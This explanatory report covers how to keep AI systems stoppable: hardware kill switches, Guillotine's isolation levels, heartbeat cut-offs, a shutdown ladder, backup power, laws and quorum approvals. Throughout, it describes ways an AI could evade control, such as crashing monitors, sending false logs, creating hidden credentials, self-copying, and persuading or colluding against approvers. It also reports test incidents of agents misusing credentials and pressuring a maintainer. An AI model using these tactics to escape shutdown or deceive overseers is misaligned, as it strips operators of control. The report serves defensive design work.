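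Each check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second on a 1.5 GHz processor. Nearly all the delay in stopping a model would therefore come from noticing the problem and deciding to act. The circuit takes up less than one millionth of the chip's area, or less than 0.0008 square millimetres on a large chip of 800 square millimetres.

Forzani tested the circuit in simulated versions of two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones, and switched computation off and on correctly. Both processors are far simpler than those in AI data centres, and a simulation can't show whether a manufactured chip would withstand a physical attack.

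The circuit's trusted computing base includes the monitor and its copy of the key. An AI that administers the monitor's computer can withhold the stop command, or use the key to restart chips that people have stopped. The chip also keeps running until a stop command arrives, so an AI can keep it running without defeating the circuit, by crashing the monitor or cutting its connection to the chip. The relay on the plant's stirrer, by contrast, stops the feed as soon as its signal disappears.

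### Guillotine's separate processors

Guillotine, the proposal for isolating dangerous models, puts the supervisor on its own hardware and shuts the model down if the supervisor loses contact with the people in charge. Mickens and colleagues did not build it, so there are no measurements of its speed or security.

Ordinary servers run a supervising program on the same processor cores (the units that carry out instructions) as the programs it supervises. Guillotine has one set of cores for the model and another for the supervisor, each with its own memory. No wiring connects the model's cores to the supervisor's memory, so protecting that memory doesn't depend on a permission setting. The separation also removes many of the side channels, a weakness of TEEs, that arise when programs share a processor.

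The supervisor is wired to the model's side. A supervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, make it run one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also lock the model's memory so the model can't add new code while running.

To use a network, disk or graphics processor, the model must write a request in a small shared area of memory. A supervisor core checks the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device for the model. A hardware limit on the number of requests keeps the model from overloading the supervisor. Checking every request to the graphics processors could slow the model considerably, but measuring the slowdown would require a working version.

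Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model works normally, through channels the supervisor checks | – |
| 2. Probation | The supervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity | Change the settings |
| 3. Severed | The model loses every channel, but its cores stay on so that people can examine its memory | Change the settings |
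| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | As level 4, but the machinery damages the cables | Replace the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Rebuild |

Levels 2 and 3 work only if the supervisor's software works. From level 4 on, the protection is physical. A model that had taken over the supervisor couldn't plug a cable back in by sending commands, unless it also controlled a maintenance robot that could do it. At level 5, the robot would also need a new cable.

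The supervisor can move the model to a stricter level by itself, but only people at a separate control console can move it to a looser one, after a vote. If the supervisor's software fails one of its own checks, it restarts at level 4.

Guillotine acts only when something raises an alarm. Its design includes a misbehaviour detector, but Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box apart from sketching several methods it could use. If the detector misses a slow, well-disguised attack, the model stays at level 1 with all its cables connected.

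### Stopping when the signal is lost

Guillotine's console and supervisor cores regularly send each other short messages called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes to level 4. Spot's stop service works in much the same way, and so would the signed permissions for the plant's heater. An AI that cut its overseers' connection to escape their control would shut itself down. The AI must not control the computer that sends the signal, just as it must not control a robot's handheld transmitter.

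Designers have to decide how many heartbeats in a row can go missing before the system shuts down. Suppose the console sends a heartbeat every second, and the network loses one in 1,000 at random. A system that shut down after one missing heartbeat would do so needlessly about 86 times a day. Waiting for three in a row would reduce this to about once in 32 years, and would give an AI that cut the link only two extra seconds.

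But real networks also lose messages in ways that aren't random. When a digger cuts a cable, no heartbeats get through until someone repairs the cable. A second link along a different route would help, with the system stopping only if heartbeats stop arriving on both links.

Whether stopping by default is worthwhile depends on what the AI does. Let *f* be the number of times a year the link fails, *C* the harm from each needless shutdown, *q* the yearly chance that the AI needs stopping while the link is down, and *H* the harm if it keeps running. The expected yearly harm is about *fC* if the AI stops by default and about *qH* if it carries on.

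For example, a company might have four link failures a year. If each resulting shutdown cost it $10,000 in lost work, it would lose $40,000 a year. If *q* is one in 1,000 and *H* is $100 million, letting the AI carry on would cost the company $100,000 a year on average, so the AI should stop. If each shutdown cost $50,000, the total would be $200,000 and the company would do better to let the AI carry on. However, an AI that meant to escape control would have a reason to cut the link if it knew that it could keep running without it, which would raise *q*.

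The choice is much harder when an AI dispatches ambulances, because a needless shutdown could kill people. Rather than give up the automatic stop, it would be better to reduce *C*, for example by having human dispatchers or an older program ready to take over within seconds. The choice is easier for the hypothetical plant because its reactor already has a safe state. A lost heartbeat there might ruin a batch but shouldn't injure anyone.

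### Six ways to stop an AI from outside

If these cut-offs are missing or fail, someone has to act from outside the machine. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out the options in the United States as a sequence of six steps. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

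| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled credentials | The developer or cloud company | The AI holds accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
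| 4. Shutting down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Compulsory network disconnection | Network companies and exchanges, and the data centre | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | The power company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

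Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already shown signs of defeating rungs 1 and 2 in tests. The agents may be able to get around monitoring, and they have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a moderately dangerous AI at a known location, because in a national catastrophe officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments presented as consulting fees.

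The firm notices nothing, because the agent sends it false logs. Cancelling the known credentials wouldn't lock the agent out, since it has created others. The developer can't shut the agent down either, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on.

Six rungs may offer less protection than their number suggests, because one AI could make several of them fail together, as with the alarm and the safety system in the plant. It could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, take over the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody gives the order. Colgan and colleagues describe the failure of every upper rung as something a hostile AI would try to cause.

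### Backup power

Operators equip data centres to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries usually take over at once, and then generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that when a power line failed outside Washington, data centres using 3.1 gigawatts moved to backup power in about 30 seconds, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. The load was twice as large as in a similar event in 2024. Suddenly disconnecting a big data centre from the grid could therefore disturb other customers while the AI inside kept running on backup power.

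Governments encourage data centres to use this equipment. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their backup generators during a heatwave, which left more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Suppose a power company disconnects a site that has ten minutes of battery power and two days of generator fuel. An AI there could keep running for two days, or longer if it can order more fuel. To stop the servers immediately, someone has to open a breaker between them and the backup supply.

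### When an AI manages the building

Computers can operate breakers, start generators and adjust cooling, and AI has begun to help manage data centres' power use. The Executive Brief's *AI told a London data center to throttle* describes a test in which an AI program instructed a London data centre to slow some of its chips. The test was based on the surge in electricity demand when people in Britain make tea during a football match.

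Asking for less computing is fairly harmless. An AI with administrative access to all of a building's controls could do much more:

| Equipment | What the AI could do | What would keep a shutdown possible |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers | Close a breaker that someone had opened remotely | A breaker that people open by hand and lock open |
| Batteries and generators | Keep the servers running after a grid cut | A cut-off between the backup supply and the servers |
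| Cooling | Overheat the servers that monitor it | Separate cooling for those servers |
| Network equipment | Restore a connection, or open another | Cables that people can unplug, with a list of every cable that leaves the building |

A shutdown system also depends on cooling, which is easy to overlook. If the monitoring servers overheat and switch themselves off, the AI can keep running unobserved. The AI can't do this if it stops whenever it loses the regular heartbeat signal from those servers.

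A hard-wired emergency button could cut the power on the servers' side of the batteries and generators. Like the plant's relay, it would have no software for the AI to change. The operator should give each room its own button, because a single button for the whole building would also stop every other customer's work, so staff might hesitate to press it.

Disconnecting the network first is often better than starting with a power cut, because it prevents the AI from acting elsewhere, does less damage, and preserves the contents of the servers' memory for investigators. But it isn't enough if the AI also controls equipment inside the building, such as a robot that swaps servers. The operator would then have to stop that equipment separately or cut the power as well.

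### Legal obstacles

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut power to an AI that had escaped control. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that US electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in such an emergency. The people who wrote the rules didn't foresee that a program in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

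PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, also currently lacks the authority to curtail power to data centres and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. It has proposed a procedure that would make data centres use backup generators when electricity runs dangerously low.

Texas has gone further with a law, signed in June 2025, that allows power cuts to data centres in grid emergencies, according to The Spokesman-Review. It is meant to prevent a repeat of the outages during the 2021 winter storm, when more than 200 people died after losing electricity. Officials couldn't count on the law to cover a dangerous AI, because such an AI doesn't cause an electricity shortage. Even if they did cut the power, the data centre's backup generators would start.

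If a company won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown, with the grid as a weak backstop. A court order to the data centre's operator could cover the generators as well as the grid connection. But Heatmap News points out that a court might take so long that the agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI rather than on how to stop it. The proposals and laws below have the same gap.

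### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to keep a means of shutting down their models. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, which would also cover ending or suspending users' access. The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It had not passed by 6 August, when its sponsor called for passage before the end of the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

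The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system and offer it to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The department could revise these definitions each year. It could order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident", which includes any of the following:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
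- the system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where practicable. Preserving the weights would rule out a response like Guillotine's level 6 unless the company kept a copy elsewhere. The department would then check compliance. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

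The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would cover a similar case. The bill also wouldn't do much about the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, because the firm probably earns too little to be covered and the developer has no control over the firm's agent.

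The bill doesn't require the shutdown mechanism to be independent of the AI. A developer could satisfy the bill's wording with a stop command on servers that the model administers. If the model disabled the command, that would be a covered incident, and the department could order a shutdown, but the developer might no longer be able to carry it out. The department could address this in its rules by requiring a shutdown mechanism that the model can't alter, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

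### California and Montana

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety. The order revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom asked experts to consider the idea (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*) but didn't require companies to have a kill switch.

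The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when companies refused to contain a system themselves, and that developers would have to show they could shut their models down.

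These are only recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until 7 December. Verification and demonstrations could help, because an outside auditor might notice that a model can edit its own stop command. But the governor's office doesn't mention a requirement that the stop mechanism be separate from the AI. A demonstration with a cooperative model also wouldn't show whether the mechanism works when a model interferes with it.

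Montana's law deals with AI that controls critical infrastructure, so it is closer to the case of the plant. As originally written, Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control such a facility to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required a fallback for running the facility without the AI, reviewed and tested every year.

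Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. The final law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), only requires the facility's operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account, and the operator can write it after the AI is already running. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the act as requiring shutdowns.

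| Measure | Status | Must people be able to stop the AI? | Must the stop be outside the AI's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; not passed by 6 August 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | No |
| California's recommendations | Published in November 2026; not law | Yes, if legislators adopt them | Not mentioned by the governor's office |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force since April 2025 | No | No |

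The fallback that Montana's legislators deleted would have come closest to requiring independence, because a facility that can run without its AI needs some controls that the AI doesn't operate. The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter on this point than any of these measures, since nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after someone gives a stop command, but it applies to machinery, not to data centres.

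### Copies that keep running

Shutting down one data centre doesn't stop copies of an AI in others. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run models to be more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that train them. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can restart elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order. They say some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

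Sending out a model whose weights take up one terabyte would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If hardware limited the connection to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, which might be long enough for someone to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an agent that uses a model running on the model developer's servers. Such an agent may need to copy only its instructions and passwords, which takes almost no time. But the developer can still refuse to run the model for it.

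When the danger comes from a particular machine, a cut-off at that machine can protect people nearby even if nobody can find every copy of the AI. If a plant disconnects its control network from outside networks and its valves close, copies of the agent elsewhere can't open them without finding another way in or a person to help.

### Wrongful shutdowns

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A mistake could harm everyone who depends on the system. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey while the department took up to five days to decide.

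False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If an automatic detector checked 1,000 AI systems once a day and wrongly raised the alarm in one check out of 100,000, it would produce between three and four false alarms a year. If there were also one real incident a year, nearly four out of five alarms would be false.

That is a good reason to start with measures that people can reverse. Guillotine's levels allow this, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have the department consider slowing the AI down, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version before a full shutdown. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But trying milder measures one after another takes time, and there may not be much if an AI can copy itself in 13 minutes. A plant or hospital that has practised working without its AI can cope with an earlier shutdown.

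### A new target for attackers

A remote cut-off gives attackers a new way to cause damage. If millions of chips contained Forzani's circuit and accepted the same key, anyone who stole the key could disable them all. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage from the theft of one key, but the organisation would still have to store all the keys. A hardware security module could protect them from being copied, but not from misuse through an account with permission to send commands.

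A system that stops by default is easier for an attacker to shut down. An attacker needs the key to halt a chip that waits for a signed stop command, but may only need to cut a cable to halt a system that relies on regular heartbeat signals to keep running. Owners have to accept some of this risk if they want to prevent an AI from avoiding shutdown by cutting the same cable.

The attacker could also be an AI. An agent with access to the stop controls for a company's other systems could shut down the model that reviews its actions, or an agent competing with it for computers. It could do so without technical skill by persuading the person in charge that the other system was dangerous. The people who can order a shutdown therefore need evidence that doesn't come only from the AI that would benefit from the shutdown.

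## Dividing authority among people

Many safeguards depend on a person who turns a key, approves a bypass or orders a shutdown. An AI with access through people can try to mislead that person. Separation of duties makes this harder. Under this rule, no single person or system can complete a critical action alone, so the AI has to mislead several people, or mislead one and get past whoever checks that person's work.

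### Bypass permits

Suppose a technician at the hypothetical plant must switch off the 180 °C trip for two hours to replace the reactor's temperature sensor. HSE asks owners to authorise and record every such override, and they can do both with a written permit. The technician writes on the permit which trip will be off, why and until when. A safety engineer with no production targets decides whether the work can go ahead and sets conditions, such as requiring the reactor to be empty. The shift supervisor checks that the reactor is empty, then hands over the key to the bypass switch. After the work, a second technician tests the trip before the supervisor closes the permit.

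Suppose a technician at a chemical plant can't get the key to a switch without an engineer's signature, and the engineer never operates the switch. If an AI agent plans the maintenance, drafts the permit and runs the screen that shows the reactor is empty, everyone who signs is still relying on the agent. If the agent also administers the computer that stores the permits, it can add the signatures itself. The plant could use paper permits to keep the agent from adding signatures, and a supervisor could check that the reactor is empty by reading a level gauge at the reactor.

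### Two people in one place

Under a two-person rule, two people carry out or watch the same step together. The US Air Force (2020) applies such a rule to nuclear weapons, to reduce and detect opportunities for a lone person to do something wrong or unauthorised. The Air Force marks out "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing suggests that they did.

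Both members of a two-person team must be certified under a programme that assesses their reliability, and both must know the task well enough to spot a wrong action promptly. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and neither can a guard at the entrance and someone inside. By the same standard, a supervisor who can't read the plant agent's code doesn't count as the second person when the agent changes it.

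For one kind of maintenance at missile sites, the Air Force secures an entrance with two padlocks and splits the combinations so that nobody knows both. In one version of the procedure, the crew also seals the door and confirms the seal's serial number with someone off site.

Knowledge can also disqualify people. The US defence department bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon (DoD, 2024). Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority. An AI agent that maintains a plant's safety documents has information about the plant's weaknesses, which is one more reason to keep it away from the safety controls.

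The Air Force allows exceptions to its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or a weapon. An AI that can fake an emergency could exploit a similar exception at a plant. The plant could limit its exception to actions that stop the process and still require two people to restart it.

A two-person rule can be enforced by placing the controls too far apart for one person to reach both. On the Titan II, an American Cold War missile, two keys had to be turned at the same time in switches separated this way (Wellerstein, *Two-man rule*, 2018). But an AI could operate both switches if it controlled two robots or could send commands to the switches directly. A rule that relies on distance therefore needs a separate check that two humans are present.

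### Quorum keys

A quorum requires at least *k* people out of a group of *n*, and cryptography can build that requirement into the key itself. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, hides the key on a curve. For *k* = 2, the curve is a straight line. If the key is 7, the organiser picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three people the values of 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the line and read off 7 at *x* = 0. One person alone can't, because many lines pass through a single point, and each gives a different key.

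For a larger *k*, the organiser uses a curve of degree *k* − 1. Real systems also do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that someone with fewer than *k* shares learns nothing about the key.

The computer that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key. An AI that administers that computer can copy the key once enough people have entered their shares. Owners therefore use a hardware security module, which keeps the key inside its enclosure.

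Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, take similar care over their most important keys. Anyone who copied such a "root" key could impersonate many websites. ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, created new root keys in a documented ceremony in front of witnesses. One of the resulting certificates is valid until September 2045, so a secret copy of its key made on the first day could be useful for twenty years. Witnesses have to be present when the key is created, because examining the original later wouldn't reveal that a copy exists.

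The ceremonies for the key that secures the internet's domain-name system show how a quorum works. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a participant's account, describes security modules that never connect to a network and that staff switch on only under strict procedures. According to ICANN, which coordinates domain names, the equipment doesn't work unless all the required experts are present. To use the key, an AI with administrative access to every networked computer in the organisation would still have to deceive the people at the ceremony or tamper with what they bring to sign.

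### Guillotine's voting rule

Guillotine, the proposed system for isolating dangerous models, has seven administrators. At least five must agree to loosen a model's isolation, but only three to tighten it. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers to favour safety and to withstand a model that has manipulated some of the administrators.

To get a looser level, the model has to mislead five of the seven administrators into voting for it. Blocking a stricter level also requires misleading five, because three votes are enough to impose one.

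More generally, suppose there are *n* administrators, and it takes *a* votes to loosen a safeguard and *b* to tighten it. A wrongful loosening requires *a* compromised administrators, and blocking a tightening requires *n* − *b* + 1. With *n* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, each requires five. The two uncompromised administrators then can't reverse a wrongful loosening by themselves, because tightening takes three votes.

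Suppose the model misleads each administrator with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that it misleads five or more is

*P* = 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about one in 5,700. If one administrator decided alone, the chance would be one in 10.

Because the system favours safety, three misled administrators are enough to impose a needless restriction or block a justified loosening. The chance that the AI misleads at least three is about 2.6%. An emergency stop button is even more cautious, because any one person can press it. With seven people near the button, the chance that the AI could mislead at least one of them into pressing it is about 52%, so such a button is acceptable only where a needless stop does little harm.

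### When everyone reads the same display

The figure of 0.00018 assumes that the administrators make separate mistakes. But suppose they all judge the model from the same display, and there is a 5% chance that the model has falsified it well enough to mislead all seven. In the other 95% of cases, they still err independently. The chance that five or more are wrong is now

*P* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00018 ≈ 0.05,

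or one in 20. The shared display makes a wrongful loosening almost 300 times more likely, although the rule still requires five votes. Requiring all seven votes wouldn't help, because the display misleads all seven.

Separate sources of information help more than extra votes, but their benefit depends on how the administrators use them. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that the model has a 5% chance of falsifying each display, independently of the others.

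| What the administrators see | Chance of a wrongful loosening |
|---|---|
| Information that the model can't falsify for all of them at once | 0.00018 |
| One display for all seven | 0.05 |
| Three displays, with three administrators at one and two at each of the others | 0.009 |
| All three displays for everyone, and nobody votes to loosen unless all three agree | 0.0003 |

Splitting the administrators among three displays helps less than showing everyone all three, because falsifying two displays can mislead four or five people. When the administrators compare all three, the model has to falsify every one. For tightening, they would instead need to vote for a stricter level if any display showed a problem, which would cause more false alarms.

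If the model administers the computers behind all three displays, it may falsify them together, and the risk returns to about 5%. The trusted computing base *T* of the vote includes both the displays and the people who read them. Anyone auditing a quorum should therefore check where each voter's information comes from, as well as who holds the keys.

### How easily people go along

People may not use an independent source of information even when they have one. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid didn't report, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training about over-reliance led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they still missed as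 many unreported problems. A second person may therefore add little protection if both people begin with the computer's advice.

Experience only partly protects people from deferring to an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the most experienced group was right 82% of the time and the least experienced group 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 46% and 20%, even though the radiologists could check each suggestion against the scan. Asking approvers to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's would give them a reason to look at the evidence first.

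An AI can also argue its case. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, try to steer quiz takers towards particular answers. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, and the quiz takers earned one for correct answers. The model still persuaded quiz takers more often than the humans did, towards both right and wrong answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political questions with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate.

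Neither experiment involved trained staff deciding whether to remove a safeguard, and both used models that developers have since surpassed. The experiments give a reason to doubt the 0.1 in the calculation, though they don't supply a value to replace it. The result is very sensitive to that number. If the model misleads each administrator with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the chance of misleading at least five rises by a factor of about 160, from 0.00018 to 0.029, even with no shared display.

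The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which a model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, which shows that one careful person can be enough to block such an attempt. If a quorum system counts accounts rather than people, however, it could count one AI with fake accounts several times.

### Keeping the AI out of approvals

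Meeting in person makes impersonation much harder. When seven administrators meet in one room to approve loosening a safeguard, each with a physical key, they can see that seven people are present. An AI that controls the company's email, telephones and video calls can't add a participant. But it could still have misled the administrators before they arrived, so they may approve a change they should reject.

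Separate instruments address that second problem. If the agent asks to raise the reactor's limit, the safety engineer could read a thermometer that isn't on the plant's network and have an outside laboratory test the new mixture. For a software change, a reviewer could compile the code on a computer that the agent has never administered. Each approver should use a different source where possible, and all should refuse the request if the sources disagree.

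Rotation gives an AI less time to work on any one person. If the plant draws each week's approvers by lot, the agent can't tell in advance whom it needs to win over unless it manages the rota. But a newcomer may not know the process well enough to recognise a dangerous request. The Air Force's standard, that both people must be able to spot a wrong action, limits how widely a plant can rotate the job. The plant could, for instance, train 15 engineers and draw from them.

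The agent also has to stay out of the approval process, which includes more than the vote. An AI that summarises requests decides what the approvers read. One that sorts their messages can bury a colleague's warning, and one that keeps the calendar can schedule a vote for when the most sceptical administrator is away. The agent will usually have to submit the request, because it knows what it wants to change. After that, people should handle the request with tools the agent doesn't run, and they should be able to talk to each other without going through it.

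### Speed, staffing and fatigue

Three administrators may need several minutes to read an alarm, confirm it and vote for a stricter level, but a robot arm can injure someone in less than a second. For machines like that, the relay or safety controller should act first, and people should vote only on whether to restart.

Voters also have to be available. Suppose each of the seven administrators has a 30% chance of being unreachable at night. There is then about a 3% chance that fewer than three can respond, in which case a vote to tighten would fail. The chance that fewer than five can respond is 35%, but a vote to loosen can usually wait until morning. The owner could avoid the 3% risk by keeping three administrators on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week with 40-hour schedules would take about 13 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness.

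The domain-name ceremonies show how much effort this can take. ICANN counts around fifty experts who take part directly, including three groups of seven from the wider internet community. Even with a detailed script, the ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. One of the officers, writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that a ceremony in April 2025 was the first in two years without an exception to the script. An exception needn't be a security problem, but each one requires people to decide on the spot whether it is safe. If a team had grown used to granting harmless exceptions, an AI could more easily get a dangerous one approved.

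Frequent requests wear approvers down. If the plant agent files 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, every approver spends six hours and 40 minutes a day on them. Most will be routine, so approvers have an incentive to stop reading them. An agent that works quickly will produce many requests even if it doesn't intend to wear approvers down. If fixed limits handle the routine changes and people review only requests to loosen a safeguard, approvers may get two or three a week and can spend an hour on each.

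### Models as insiders

Companies already divide authority because employees make mistakes and sometimes steal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in his essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026) that companies should treat AI models the same way. He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious. He wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

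Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and no model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence for judging it. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He presents this as engineering that companies can start on without first solving the problem of giving models the right goals.

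Limited privileges and separate records restrict a model as much as they restrict an employee, but vetting and punishment are harder to transfer. An Air Force member who ignores the two-person rule breaks military law, but a model has no career or liberty to lose. An employee can also be in only one place, while a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weaknesses. An insider programme designed for staff therefore needs tighter technical limits when the insider is a model.

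A company may want to replace human approvers with two AI reviewers to save money. If both reviewers are copies of the same model and read the same request, the second adds little protection, because an argument that convinces one will probably convince the other. Models from different developers may share fewer blind spots, but they can still rely on the same falsified log. An agent that administers both reviewers' servers also controls both votes, whichever models they run.

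The reviewers might also cooperate with the agent. In the UK test, the institute ran the agents separately, but one publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Approvals from two AI systems therefore shouldn't count as independent unless the company can show that the systems don't share a model, an information source or an administrator, and can't communicate.

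Nadella encourages companies to have models test and verify each other, but warns that this can create "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another. A company can get much of the benefit and limit the risk if it lets an AI reviewer object to a request to loosen a safeguard but never approve one. If the reviewer fails or colludes, the request still needs as many human votes as before. The human approvers should hear its objections only after they have recorded their own judgement, because they may otherwise take its silence as approval.

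## Whether an AI able to remove a safeguard would do so

Some owners will give an AI more access than their safeguards can withstand. A company might let one agent administer all its servers, or run a maintenance robot that can open every cabinet on the site. People's safety then depends on the AI's disposition, meaning how it tends to act. Much of the research on such dispositions concerns whether an AI lets people switch it off.

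### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot that is indifferent to its own existence has a reason to avoid being switched off, because staying in operation is a step towards nearly any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his reasoning this way and borrows an example from Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors: a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Some people have argued instead that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

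Suppose the hypothetical plant's agent aims to make 100 tonnes of product a week. If people switch it off on Wednesday, the plant will make about 40 that week. An agent that compares its options only by tonnage will rate disabling the off switch above leaving it alone.

Omohundro's argument describes an agent that considers every option and picks the one with the highest score. Language models learn from human writing and from rewards, and may never consider disabling a switch. The argument is a reason to expect some resistance, but only tests can show how often a particular model resists.

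Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to change an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. One obvious idea is a bonus for being shut down. Say the plant agent values a full week's production at 100 and an interrupted week at 40. A bonus of 50 raises the value of the interrupted week to 90, so the agent still gains by disabling the switch. A bonus of 70 raises it to 110, which gives the agent a reason to provoke people into switching it off. Only a bonus of 60 avoids both problems, and the bonus needed changes as the week's output grows.

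Even with the right bonus, the agent is only indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found that this was the best they could achieve. An indifferent agent has no reason to disable the switch or to maintain it. If repairing a faulty switch meant losing an hour's production, the agent would leave it broken.

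### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the AI unsure of what people want. In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to a human, who does know. The robot's only aim is to get her as much value as possible. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can announce the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

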